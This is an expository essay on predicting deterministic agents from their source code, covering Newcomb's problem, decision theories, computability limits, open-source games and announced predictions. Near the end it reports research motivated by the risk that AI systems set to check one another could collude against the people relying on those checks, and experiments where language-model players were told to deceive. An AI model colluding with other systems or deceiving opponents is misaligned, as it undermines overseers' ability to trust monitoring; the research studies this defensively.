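# Predicting a deterministic agent from its source code: whether its choice is fixed, and what it ought to do

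## How can a program's choice be known before the program makes it?

A deterministic program gives the same output every time it runs with the same source code and the same input. The source code is the text of the program's instructions, and the input is everything else the run depends on, such as a typed number, a file, a camera feed or the time on the machine's clock. A program that compares options and outputs one of them can be called an agent, and its output a choice. Anyone who has a deterministic agent's code, its complete input and enough computing time can, in principle, learn the choice before the agent makes it.

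Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have asked whether the agent still has options in that case, how it can reason about options it will not take, and whether it makes sense to say that it ought to take one of them. These questions are closely related to the old dispute over free will and determinism. A program makes the dispute more concrete, because people can read the code that determines its choice.

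The word "complete" matters in the definition because many programs that seem to behave randomly calculate their numbers from a single starting number, the seed. If the seed counts as part of the input, these programs are deterministic. Some agents also randomise on purpose, as a good poker player does. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, points out that this changes less than one might expect. Two copies of one program may both decide to flip a coin and then act differently because the coins land differently, but the same procedure produced the same decision to flip.

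### Newcomb's problem as two functions

The standard example of a choice that someone has forecast is Newcomb's problem. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick brought it into print in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, a reliable predictor has forecast the choice, putting the million in the opaque box on a forecast of one-boxing and leaving it empty on a forecast of two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except the forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the four combinations:

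| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent takes one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Agent takes two boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In the usual story the agent is a person and the predictor's method is a mystery. With a program as the agent the mystery goes away. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, wrote the whole problem as two short functions, a function being a named piece of program that returns a value when some other piece of program calls it. The function agent() returns 1 for one box or 2 for both boxes. The function world() works out how much money the agent gets. Lightly tidied, it looks like this:

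```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000         # the prediction
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)   # the choice
```

The function agent() can be any code that returns 1 or 2. If it returns 1, the line for box2 calls agent(), gets 1, and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box. In this call, the predictor runs the agent before the agent's turn and fills the box to match. The last line then calls agent() again, and this second call is the choice. It also returns 1, so the agent leaves the $1,000 in the transparent box and world() returns 1,000,000. If agent() returns 2 instead, the first call leaves the opaque box empty, the second adds the $1,000 from the transparent box, and world() returns 1,000.

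A deterministic agent() that takes no input returns the same value on every call, which rules out two cells of the table. To collect $1,001,000, it would have to return 1 on the first call and 2 on the second, and to get nothing it would have to do the reverse. An agent that reads the clock could one-box early and two-box late, but the clock reading is an input. To run that agent on the right input, a predictor would have to set the clock forward.

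Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, describes how a predictor could know the choice of an AI running on an ordinary digital computer. The predictor copies the AI's state, runs the copy in the same artificial environment on a faster machine, and reads off the choice before the original has started to deliberate. The environment has to be closed, with no live video from outside for instance, because otherwise the copy and the original could receive different input. Neal thinks that near-perfect prediction of a person would require a detailed simulation of that person's thoughts, which is very far beyond present technology and may be impossible. He also insists that the AI version is not the standard Newcomb problem, and that the right choice for an AI might differ from the right choice for a human being. Conclusions about programs therefore need further argument before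 they are applied to people. Still, ordinary computing is enough to know a program's choice in advance, although computability theory limits what a predictor can learn from source code.

### Three senses of "fixed"

Writers on the subject call the agent's choice "fixed", or use similar words, in at least three different senses, and some of the apparent paradox comes from confusing these senses.

In one sense, a program's choice is fixed by logic, because its output follows from its code and input as a sum follows from the numbers in it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare a decision procedure that outputs "cooperate" on some input to the sum 6288 + 1048. There is no possible world in which the procedure outputs "defect" on that same input, just as there is none in which the sum is not 7336. If the code of agent() yields 1, it does so whether or not anyone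 ever builds a machine to run it. If a hardware fault makes a computer print 2, the computer has failed to compute agent(). The logical sense also explains how a prediction can match a choice although neither causes the other. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe show the same answer to the same sum, even if their designs differ, and a predictor's model of the agent can match the agent in the same way.

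A choice can also be fixed physically. If the laws of nature are deterministic, then those laws and the state of the world at some earlier time allow only one future. This applies to people as well as programs. On his blog, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes two intuitions that seem unable to both be true under deterministic laws. The first is that if you had chosen differently, you would not have broken a law of nature. The second is that the initial conditions of the universe would still have been the same.

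The logical and physical senses differ, though they are easy to confuse when the agent is a program because both seem to imply that the machine has no alternative. Physics may not be deterministic, and computers have quantum parts like everything else, but engineers build digital computers so that one can copy and rerun their states exactly, as Neal notes. Logic determines what agent() returns, but not whether the machine on the desk is running agent() or some other program. That depends on the machine's history, such as who installed what on it.

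In the last sense, a choice may be "fixed" because somebody already knows what it will be. One party can know this while another doesn't. A predictor who has run agent() knows the output, but an agent halfway through its computation does not. If nobody has run the program, perhaps nobody knows the output, even though the code determines it. Good forecasts do not require determinism either. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians in which a predictor gets 80% of choices right, perhaps by using library loans, church membership lists or bowling scores. Such records can help predict a resident's choice without limiting her to one option.

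None of these senses supports the idea that the choice makes no difference. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, discusses the image of a future already written in a book, where the outcome arrives whatever the agent decides, and argues that determinism gives no reason to believe in such a book. In the function world(), for example, the payoff depends only on what agent() returns. An agent that returns 1 gets a thousand times as much as an agent that returns 2, although both are equally deterministic.

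### The puzzle

With these senses apart, one can state the puzzle as three claims:

1. The agent's code and input settle its output.
2. The predictor knows the output before the agent produces it.
3. We can still ask what the agent should do.

Asking what an agent should do normally means comparing its options, but if the code settles the output, there seems to be only one option to look at. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) raises this problem for a deterministic decision procedure in a deterministic environment. The procedure will select exactly one action, so it is unclear which actions it "could" have taken. Even with a list of actions, evaluating them requires describing a world in which a deterministic piece of the environment does something it does not do. Soares and Fallenstein thought that no satisfactory theory of how to do this existed.

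Topper puts the same difficulty in symbols. Let *f* be the decision procedure and *x* the problem it faces. Suppose that *b* is the best action and that *f* is good enough to find it, so *f(x) = b*. To find that *b* is best, the procedure has to compare it with some other action *c*, which means working out what would happen if *f(x) = c*. But *f(x) = c* is false in the way that a wrong sum is false, so a procedure that chooses well has to draw sensible conclusions from an impossible assumption. Topper adds that it does not matter whether one asks beforehand ("what will happen if I choose *c*?") or afterwards ("what would have happened if I had chosen *c*?"), since both questions require working out what follows from *f(x) = c*.

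The predictor makes all this easier to see but doesn't cause it. If we delete the first call to agent() and always put the million in the opaque box, the code still determines the agent's output, and comparing 1 with 2 still means considering an output that the program does not have. The predictor adds a second place where the output matters. Suppose agent() returns 1, and we ask what world() would return if agent() returned 2. The answer is $1,000 if both calls return 2, but $1,001,000 if only the call in the last line does. The code doesn't settle which case to consider, because its two calls never return different values.

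### Three decision theories

Decision theories differ on that question. Under the three that matter most here, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability if the agent takes that act. The theories differ in which probability they use. To keep the arithmetic simple, let money stand for utility and let the predictor be right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes.

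Under **causal decision theory (CDT)**, an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes this quantity as *E(U(a))*, the expected utility if an outside intervention set the act to *a*. The act cannot change what is already in the opaque box. If the agent assigns probability *p* to the million being there, taking one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000 in expectation, and taking both is worth $1,000 more. This holds for any *p*, so the agent takes both.

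Under **evidential decision theory (EDT)**, an agent should choose the act that would be the best news, meaning the one with the highest *E(U | A = a)*, the expected utility given that the agent does *a*. The expected utility is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for one-boxing and 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000 for two-boxing, so an EDT agent takes one box.

**Functional decision theory (FDT)** tells an agent to choose as if it were settling the output of its decision procedure everywhere that output matters, including inside predictors. The agent therefore imagines the forecast changing along with its choice, and takes one box. Yudkowsky and Soares set out the theory, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presented it in *The Journal of Philosophy*.

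CDT varies the call in the last line of the listing and leaves the contents of box2 alone, while FDT varies both calls together. EDT uses what the last line's call returns to estimate what box2 probably holds. With these sums of money, EDT favours one box once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, so the conflict can arise even with a predictor that is far from perfect. EDT and FDT agree in Newcomb's problem but not in general. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a fictional lesion that causes both a love of smoking and cancer, in a world where smoking itself is harmless. An agent following the standard form of EDT gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, whereas agents following CDT or FDT smoke because none of the lesion's effects depend on their decision. Sjölander reports no consensus on which of these theories is right.

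The main answers to the puzzle differ in what must be given up or reinterpreted. J. L. Mackie, in a 1977 discussion that Neal cites, called the question of what to do in Newcomb's problem "idle" if the agent's previous character determines the choice. Compatibilists think there is still something to ask, because choice, ability or responsibility can exist in a deterministic world. Neal adopts this view when he uses "free" in its ordinary sense, and he credits the philosopher James Joyce with working out how freedom of choice fits the conditions of the problem. On Yudkowsky's account, an agent has to imagine worlds in which its own computation returns something else, and it can do so because it does not yet know which of those worlds are impossible. Causal decision theorists generally hold the past fixed and ask what the act would cause. Neal agrees with them but thinks the predictor's method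 can reverse their usual advice to take both boxes. A person who might be the predictor's simulation has a causal reason to take one box, because the simulation's choice determines whether that box is filled. Another approach applies the "ought" to the code, or in a person to the disposition behind the act, instead of to the act itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version open to causal decision theorists, on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box even though one-boxing is irrational when the moment comes.

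## What can a predictor with the source code work out, and what can it not?

In the function world(), the predictor simply calls agent(), waits for a 1 or a 2, and fills the opaque box to match. A predictor with less time or less information may have to try to prove a theorem about the agent's output, or rely on a simpler model that agrees with the agent on the case at hand.

### Running, proving and modelling

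A predictor can find out what the agent will choose by running its code, without understanding how the code works, as long as it has the complete input and enough time and the program eventually stops. Some inputs may not be available yet. If the agent will look at a camera feed tomorrow morning, nobody can run it on that feed tonight. An unknown random seed is also a missing input, but the predictor can run the program once for each possible seed and count the results. If the seed is one of 256 equally likely numbers and the program one-boxes on 192 of them, the best available forecast is a 75% chance of one-boxing. Running the program may also take too long. If the agent deliberates for an hour, a predictor with the same hardware also needs an hour, so forecasting the choice in advance requires a faster machine or an earlier start.

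A proof can get around some of these obstacles. Suppose agent() is long and complicated, but it always halts and every path through its code returns 1. A predictor who sees this knows the output for every input and every seed. A proof can also be far quicker than running the program. *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021) describes a program that reads a string of *n* binary digits, calculates the 2ⁿ-th prime number, and halts without printing anything. No computer could finish the run for a string of 1,000 digits, but a few lines of reasoning are enough to prove that the output is empty.

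Proofs can also be very long, and a predictor has to give up searching at some point. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study programs that look for proofs of at most *k* symbols. They stress that failing to find a proof that an agent will do something is not the same as finding a proof that it won't. Confirming that a search has failed can also take more work than the search itself. Their example, put in terms of yes and no, is a program that searches for a proof, at most *k* symbols long, that it will answer no. It answers yes if it finds one and no if it doesn't. If it found one, it would answer yes and the proof's conclusion would be false, which cannot happen in a sound proof system (one that proves only true statements). We can therefore tell that the search fails and the program answers no, but the system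 has no proof of that answer within *k* symbols, or the search would have found it.

A simple model of an agent is sometimes enough to predict its choice. In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) recalls that for years he and his wife ate lunch at a restaurant in Santa Fe, where he would study the menu at length, feel that anything was possible, and order the same half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew what he would order, and she didn't need to simulate his brain. Krumm and Müller give a similar example: astronomers can predict a planet's orbit without tracking its gas molecules. Such models take little computation and don't even require the source code. But a model that matched the agent in past cases may not match it in the next one. Duclaux and colleagues note that if an observer knows a program only from its behaviour on a set of test inputs, the program can behave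 differently on any other input without the observer noticing. A predictor who has the code can try to prove that the simple model and the agent agree on the input in question.

### No method predicts every program

Computability theory limits all of these methods. In the 1930s Alan Turing showed that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and every input, whether the run will ever finish. Lloyd applies Turing's argument to "deciders", systems that take a yes-or-no question and either answer it or run forever.

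Suppose someone had written a function forecast(d, k) that always finishes and always returns the correct forecast of what decider *d* will do with question *k*: "yes", "no" or "never". A program's code is a string of symbols, so one can hand a decider its own code as the question. One can then write a new decider:

```
def contrary(k):
    if forecast(k, k) == "yes":
        return "no"
    else:
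        return "yes"
```

Let *c* be the code of contrary, and give contrary *c* as its question. If forecast(c, c) is "yes", contrary(c) returns "no". If the forecast is "no" or "never", contrary(c) returns "yes". The forecast is wrong in every case, so the function forecast cannot exist.

Lloyd adds that no general method can sort the predictable decisions from the rest. Letting the predictor make mistakes or admit that it doesn't know helps a little. Any one algorithm will still fail on some fraction of cases, although better algorithms can make that fraction smaller. The argument doesn't depend on determinism, so it also covers deciders that use randomness or quantum mechanics.

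In practice most deciders have deadlines. Lloyd therefore considers deciders limited to *T* steps, where *T* depends on the length of the code and the question, and he treats a failure to answer by the deadline as a no. A predictor can forecast any such decider by running it until the deadline, but no general method can always finish within *T* steps. Lloyd shows this with an argument that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. If such a method existed, a decider could apply it to its own code and reverse the answer before its deadline, ignoring the short time the reversal takes, and the forecast would again be wrong. Hartmanis and Stearns also showed that on the order of *T*² steps are enough to compute the reversed answers, so a general method need not take enormously longer than *T*.

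Both results limit a predictor that has to handle all programs. A predictor that faces a single program can run it, provided the program halts on the input in question. For any single yes-or-no answer, either print("yes") or print("no") is a program that forecasts it correctly, though we may not know which. The predictor in Newcomb's problem has to be right only about the agents it meets, and it could refuse to play with agents that take too long.

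Lloyd sometimes claims more than he proves. He writes that anyone who wants to know a decision must put in at least as much effort as the decider did, but his proof shows only that every general method is slower than the decider in some cases. The prime-number program and his wife's predictions at lunch are both counterexamples to the stronger claim.

Lloyd mainly wants to explain why people feel free. If a decider can simulate any program, including itself, the same arguments apply when it tries to predict its own decisions, so it has no general way to learn what it will decide that is quicker than deciding. Lloyd proposes a test in which a system asks itself four questions: Am I a decider? Do I use reasoning that a computer could simulate? Can I model my own behaviour and that of others? Can I predict my decisions beforehand? A system that truthfully answers yes to all but the last is likely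 to believe that it has free will, though the test doesn't settle whether that belief is true. Lloyd thinks a phone's operating system could answer this way, whereas a thermostat is too simple to model itself.

### Does a good prediction contain the agent?

Computational irreducibility is Stephen Wolfram's idea that for many processes there is no quicker way to learn the outcome than to go through all the steps. Wolfram thought this was the origin of the apparent freedom of the human will, but Selmer Bringsjord objected that a will can seem free without being free. Krumm and Müller start from Wolfram's idea but want to address freedom itself as well as the feeling of it, so they ask how a process's outputs can be reproduced rather than how quickly. They say a process has "computational sourcehood" if one can typically reproduce its outputs only by running an almost exact step-by-step simulation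 of everything relevant in it.

Krumm and Müller give the example of a cook, John Smith, who chooses each morning among thousands of breakfasts. One day he remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. In a deterministic world, a machine could scan his apartment the night before and simulate it on a computer inside a safe. The simulation might finish before breakfast or after it. Krumm and Müller argue that the timing shouldn't affect whether John is free, because in either case the computer reached his decision without him. They think it matters more whether the simulation had to include something that corresponds to John's thoughts about his wife. If it did, we can identify John with the pattern of those thoughts, and that pattern was the source of the decision both in the safe and in the kitchen.

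Krumm and Müller conjecture that most programs are like John in this respect. A universal machine is one that can reproduce the output of any program from a description of that program. They conjecture that, for most programs, every universal machine does this by some form of step-by-step simulation. Textbook universal machines work this way. The one Krumm and Müller describe keeps the simulated program's current state in one stretch of memory and its rules in another. It repeatedly looks up the rule that applies and makes the change, so an observer could read off each stage of the original computation.

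Krumm and Müller found it hard to make the conjecture precise. It can't cover all programs, since one can build a universal machine that recognises the prime-number program and skips the calculation. It also needs a rule for when one computation contains another. They first tried requiring that a simple function could read the original program's state off the state of the simulating machine. But a machine that only counts would then "contain" every program, because the function can take the count *t* and run the program for *t* steps itself. A machine that simulates a program step by step could also fail the requirement by encrypting most of the simulated memory. They finally proposed that the function should preserve structure, so that similar states of the program correspond to similar states of the machine. They did not find a rigorous definition of "similar", and they left the conjecture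 unsettled.

Even a proof of the conjecture would not show that every good predictor contains a copy of the agent, because a predictor for one agent doesn't have to be a universal machine. Neal argues that a person who might be the predictor's simulation has a causal reason to take one box. This argument requires a predictor that works by simulating the agent. If the predictor has instead proved that every path through the code returns 1, or relies on a record of what the agent did last week, it doesn't simulate the agent's deliberation, so the agent could not be its simulation.

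### Does autonomy make an agent unpredictable?

Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, makes a much stronger claim, that for any truly autonomous system there are questions about its future behaviour that no algorithm can decide. Whether this is surprising depends on the definition of "autonomous", which has three conditions. The agent has internal states that don't depend only on its immediate input. Its internal logic contributes to its actions, so outside stimuli don't fully determine them. And it can read from and write to its environment.

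A programmable thermostat with a built-in clock seems to meet all three conditions. It keeps track of the time, so at 17 degrees it turns the heating on at seven in the morning but not at midnight. It both measures and changes the room's temperature. Yet it has a limited number of internal states, and anyone with its code and the temperature readings can predict everything it does. So meeting the definition doesn't by itself make an agent unpredictable.

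The proofs rely on further assumptions. Azadi argues that an autonomous agent can imitate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and that the halting problem therefore applies to the agent. This requires the right internal rules and an environment that can serve as unlimited memory. Azadi also assumes that the agent can achieve "arbitrary goals", one of which, in the proof, is to reach the state in which the universal machine accepts its input. An agent that can do all this is already a universal computer, so some questions about it are undecidable. The same is true of an ordinary programming-language interpreter with unlimited memory, which few people would call autonomous. Azadi also denies that AI systems can have genuine agency, although none of the three conditions excludes them.

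The undecidable question is also broader, because it is whether the agent will ever reach a certain state, and a predictor would need one method that answers correctly for all possible starting states. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor only has to work out what a particular agent will do. If it has the complete input, it can find out whether that agent takes one box within its next billion steps by running it for that many steps.

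### When the agent can run the predictor

Suppose the predictor can take only a million steps, while the agent can take a billion and has the predictor's code. The agent can then run the predictor and find out what is in the opaque box. Decision theorists call this case "agent simulates predictor". The predictor can't run the agent to the end, because the run is too long and would include a run of the predictor. But it can read the agent's code and look for a short proof of what the agent will choose.

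An agent that runs the predictor and then picks whichever option pays more given the forecast will always take both boxes, because doing so pays $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty. The predictor can therefore work out the agent's choice in a few steps, without first knowing its own forecast. It forecasts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets $1,000. An agent whose whole code is "return 1", which takes only the opaque box, is just as easy to predict and gets $1,000,000.

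The first agent lost the million because it held the forecast fixed while comparing its options, not simply because it had more computing power. An agent with the same power could run the predictor, ignore the result and take one box, and a predictor that saw this in the code would fill the box. Causal decision theorists hold the forecast fixed anyway, so they would expect the first agent's loss. The case is more awkward for people who favour one-boxing on the grounds that the forecast and the choice both depend on the same code. If their agent has too little computing power to calculate the forecast, it can treat the forecast as depending on its choice, and it takes one box. With more power, it can calculate the forecast before choosing, so the content of the box looks like an established fact and the agent may conclude that it should take both. One remedy is to choose a policy before running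 the predictor. The policy "take one box whatever the result" earns the million if the agent will carry it out and the predictor can tell.

All this assumes that the predictor's limited reasoning is enough to predict the agent. If the code is too complex for a short proof and the predictor guesses one-boxing by default, an agent that takes both boxes gets $1,001,000. An agent could also run the predictor and do the opposite, like the function `contrary`, which makes any forecast by the predictor wrong.

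### Programs that read each other's code

When two programs each receive the other's source code, each is both an agent and a predictor. Game theorists call this an open-source game, in which the players submit programs that choose the actions. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs, one for each player, where no player could do better by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs.

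The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in the ordinary game, but in the open-source game both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Neither player gains by switching to a different program, because the other player's program would then defect. Moshe Tennenholtz described this equilibrium in 2004.

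This arrangement is fragile because a trivial difference between the two programs is enough to end the cooperation. Programs that run each other may never finish, because each run starts another. Duclaux and colleagues therefore focus on programs that look for proofs. Their DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof, within a set length, that the opponent will cooperate with it. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. Earlier researchers had left open what happens when these two programs play each other. The search for proofs is far too large to run in practice.

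Duclaux and colleagues used a symmetry to find the answer for the proof system they use. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in DupocBot produces CupodBot, and the same exchange turns a proof about either program into an equally long proof about the other. Their proof searches therefore either both succeed or both fail, so the two programs take opposite actions. DupocBot cannot be the one that cooperates, because it would then have proved that CupodBot cooperates when CupodBot in fact defects. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length.

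In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether large language models could predict a strategy's behavior from its source code. They gave each model 239 human-written strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly for 87.6% of the strategies in their original form, and for 84.2% after the researchers removed the comments and replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. A smaller model, Mistral Small, scored 40.2% on the original code when it answered directly and 79.7% when prompted to reason step by step. The models did worse on strategies that use randomness.

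Newer models may well score higher. However, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner got the correct answers by running the strategies for ten rounds, so a computer that ran the code would have made no mistakes on deterministic strategies. Reading code without running it is often good enough, but unlike a run or a proof, it doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

In the games, the same model, Kimi K2, wrote Python programs for both players. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, both players wrote a program after seeing the opponent's previous one. The two programs then played ten rounds, each with access to the other's code. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and a player loses two points when the other takes a coin of their colour. The researchers told some players just to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting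 anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. They repeated each pairing ten times.

Players of every type generally earned most against the cooperative type, and the players told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. The programs used the opponent's code most at the first stage, and after that they relied much more on how the opponent had behaved. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the programs also became simpler over time, and many ended up as versions of tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, so it doesn't need to predict anything from source code.

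Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to model a population in which the more successful types become more common. The plain payoff maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type. The researchers call these outcomes approximate program equilibria. In an exact program equilibrium, no player could do better by switching to any other program, but this comparison covers only three types of player.

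These experiments gave every program its opponent's full code, which is more than most agents would have in practice. Duclaux and colleagues varied how much each program knew by giving it probabilities for which of eight small programs it was facing. At a transparency level of 0, the probabilities carried no information about the opponent, and at 1 they identified it exactly. A program cooperated only if it was likely enough to be facing an opponent with which it would cooperate, and a second setting, called caution, determined how likely that had to be.

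Full cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. With caution at 0.8 and probabilities based on how similarly the eight programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but every simulated population reached full cooperation at 0.48. With caution at 0.5 the threshold was only 0.14, and with caution at 1 cooperation required full transparency. Duclaux and colleagues study this because some safety methods rely on AI systems to check one another, and systems that cooperate could collude against the people who depend on the checks. They expect advanced language models to show the same pattern, but they tested only the eight small programs. Some of their outcomes also assume an answer to an unsolved problem about how long a proof that a search has failed must be. Under the opposite answer, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but without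 a single sharp threshold.

They also proved a theorem about games in which both players can always replace their program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent. In these games, neither program can make its response depend on what the other will do. Leaving aside players who randomise between programs, the program equilibria have exactly the same outcomes as the equilibria of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Seeing part of an opponent's code can support cooperation only if that part reveals something about how the opponent will act.

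## What happens if the agent is told the prediction?

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor keeps its forecast secret until the agent has chosen. If someone instead announces the forecast beforehand, the announcement becomes part of the agent's input, and a forecast that would have been right if kept secret may be wrong once the agent hears it.

### Three programs that hear the forecast

Let *x* be the announced forecast, 1 for one box or 2 for both. Each of these programs receives *x* and returns a choice:

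```
def contrarian(x):
    return 3 - x

def follower(x):
    return x

def stubborn(x):
    return 1
```

| Program | Choice after hearing 1 | Choice after hearing 2 | Accurate announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| contrarian | 2 | 1 | none |
| follower | 1 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| stubborn | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any prediction announced to the contrarian is wrong, because it does the opposite, while any prediction announced to the follower comes true, because it does what was predicted. The stubborn program ignores the announcement *x* and makes the same choice either way, so one of the two possible announcements is right and the other is wrong.

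The contrarian is still deterministic, because *x* is part of its input. Anyone who knows that the announcement will be 1, including the announcer, can be certain that the contrarian will return 2. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) imagine a predictor that must print a default value if it can't find a correct one. The predictor and everyone else can then work out both the printed forecast and the choice that will follow. The predictor could seal the right answer in an envelope, as long as the contrarian never reads it.

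Rummens and Cuypers explain the difference by counting equations. Let *U* be the state of the universe at the start, *P* the announcement and *A* the act. In a deterministic universe, *P = g(U)* and *A = h(U)* for some functions *g* and *h*. An observer outside the universe needs a prediction *P\** such that *P\* = A*, and one always exists because nothing else restricts *P\**. A predictor inside the universe needs *P = A*, but the first two equations already determine both quantities, and they may differ. If the act depends on the announcement as *A = f(P)*, the predictor needs *P = f(P)*, so *P* must be a *fixed point* of *f*, a value that *f* leaves unchanged. The contrarian's function is *f(x)* = 3 − *x*, and its only fixed point is 1.5, which isn't one of the options.

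Rummens and Cuypers treat the follower as an exception and expect such equations will generally have no solution, but most of the possible ways to respond to a forecast do give one. With two options there are four ways to respond, the three above and always returning 2, and only the contrarian's has no fixed point. With ten options there are 10¹⁰ ways, and 9¹⁰ of them, about 35%, have no fixed point. How many real agents behave like contrarians is an empirical question, but a forecast can influence a choice and still be right.

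### The diagonal argument

The function `contrary`, which showed that no program can correctly forecast every decider, also does the opposite of a forecast. But it runs the forecaster on its own code, whereas the contrarian waits for someone to supply a number. Logicians call the reasoning behind `contrary` a diagonal argument, and a small table shows why. Number the programs that answer yes-or-no questions, number the questions, and write down each program's answers:

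| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Program 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Program 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| Reversed diagonal | no | no | yes |

The last row reverses each answer on the diagonal. It differs from program 1 on question 1, from program 2 on question 2, and so on, however long the table gets, so it can't match any program's row. If a forecaster could supply every entry on the diagonal, a program could use those entries to produce the last row. A complete table would have to include that program, which would then have to give the opposite of its own answer on the question with its own number.

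Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, write this argument as a program that represents an agent who falsifies predictions about herself. They avoid the contradiction by supposing that the forecaster never finishes when asked about this agent. They then argue that libertarian free will, which is incompatible with determinism, must involve something uncomputable and outside physics if it exists. The diagonal argument doesn't support that conclusion, because the agent in it is a program. If the forecaster never finishes, the agent never finishes either, because it needs the forecast before it can do the opposite.

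The philosopher Victor Gijsbers proposed that this kind of undecidability underlies every case in which announcing a prediction makes it false. Rummens disagreed in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* (2022), because in some clear cases everything remains decidable. The three-line table for the contrarian is such a case, since it involves no program that refers to its own code and no run that might go on forever.

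### When an accurate announcement exists

The contrarian's equation had the solution 1.5, halfway between the two options, which suggests announcing a probability instead of one of the options. Let *p* be the announced probability that the agent will take one box, and let *r(p)* be the probability that it does after hearing *p*. For a deterministic program, the uncertainty can come from a random seed that the announcer doesn't know. The announcement is accurate if *r(p) = p*.

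An accurate announcement always exists if *r* is continuous, meaning that it never jumps as *p* changes. Since *r(p)* lies between 0 and 1, the difference *r(p) − p* is at least zero when *p* = 0 and at most zero when *p* = 1. Without jumps, the difference must equal zero for some *p*, and announcing that *p* is accurate.

A milder contrarian might take one box with probability 1 − *p* when told that the probability is *p*. Solving *p* = 1 − *p* gives 0.5, so the announcer can truthfully say that there is a 50% chance of one-boxing. If the agent instead one-boxes with probability 0.9 − 0.6*p*, the accurate announcement is 0.5625. An agent that tends to go along with forecasts might one-box with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which has fixed points at 0, 0.5 and 1. The announcer can then choose between three accurate forecasts, and the choice affects what the agent does.

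Whether an accurate announcement is possible depends on what the announcer knows. One way to program the milder contrarian is to draw a seed *s* between 0 and 1 and take one box if *s* is less than 1 − *p*. If the announcer learns that *s* is 0.3, the program will certainly take one box for any *p* below 0.7 and both boxes for any other *p*. The probability of taking one box then jumps from 1 to 0 when *p* reaches 0.7, so no announcement is accurate. An announcer who doesn't know *s* can accurately announce 50%, although that may not be a very useful forecast.

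*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) deals with jumps by making the forecasts random. An oracle here is an idealised black box that programs can query to find out whether the probability that some program returns 1 is greater than a given number. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is higher and no if it is lower, but it may answer at random if the two are equal.

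A program can query an oracle about whether the program's own probability of returning 1 is greater than 0.5, then return 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always answered yes would be wrong because the program would never return 1, and one that always answered no would be wrong because the program would always return 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly 0.5, and the oracle is then allowed to give either answer. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can meet these conditions for all such programs at once.

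One application is Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Two deterministic programs can't both predict each other perfectly and then choose their best reply, because whichever was going to lose would switch. If both players consult the oracle and follow causal decision theory, each chooses heads with probability 0.5. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

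### Does the chooser have to believe the forecast?

Philosophers argued about announced predictions well before anyone wrote these programs. In 1950, Karl Popper argued that even in classical physics a predictor cannot predict all of its own future. According to Rummens and Cuypers, two of his three arguments concern whether a machine can hold enough information about itself, which Popper denied. The third concerns whether a computer can predict if it will be able to answer a later question about the consistency of its own information. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness results make that question undecidable. Rummens and Cuypers reply that one could build a computer that answers mathematical questions with an error message, and it could easily predict that it would do so.

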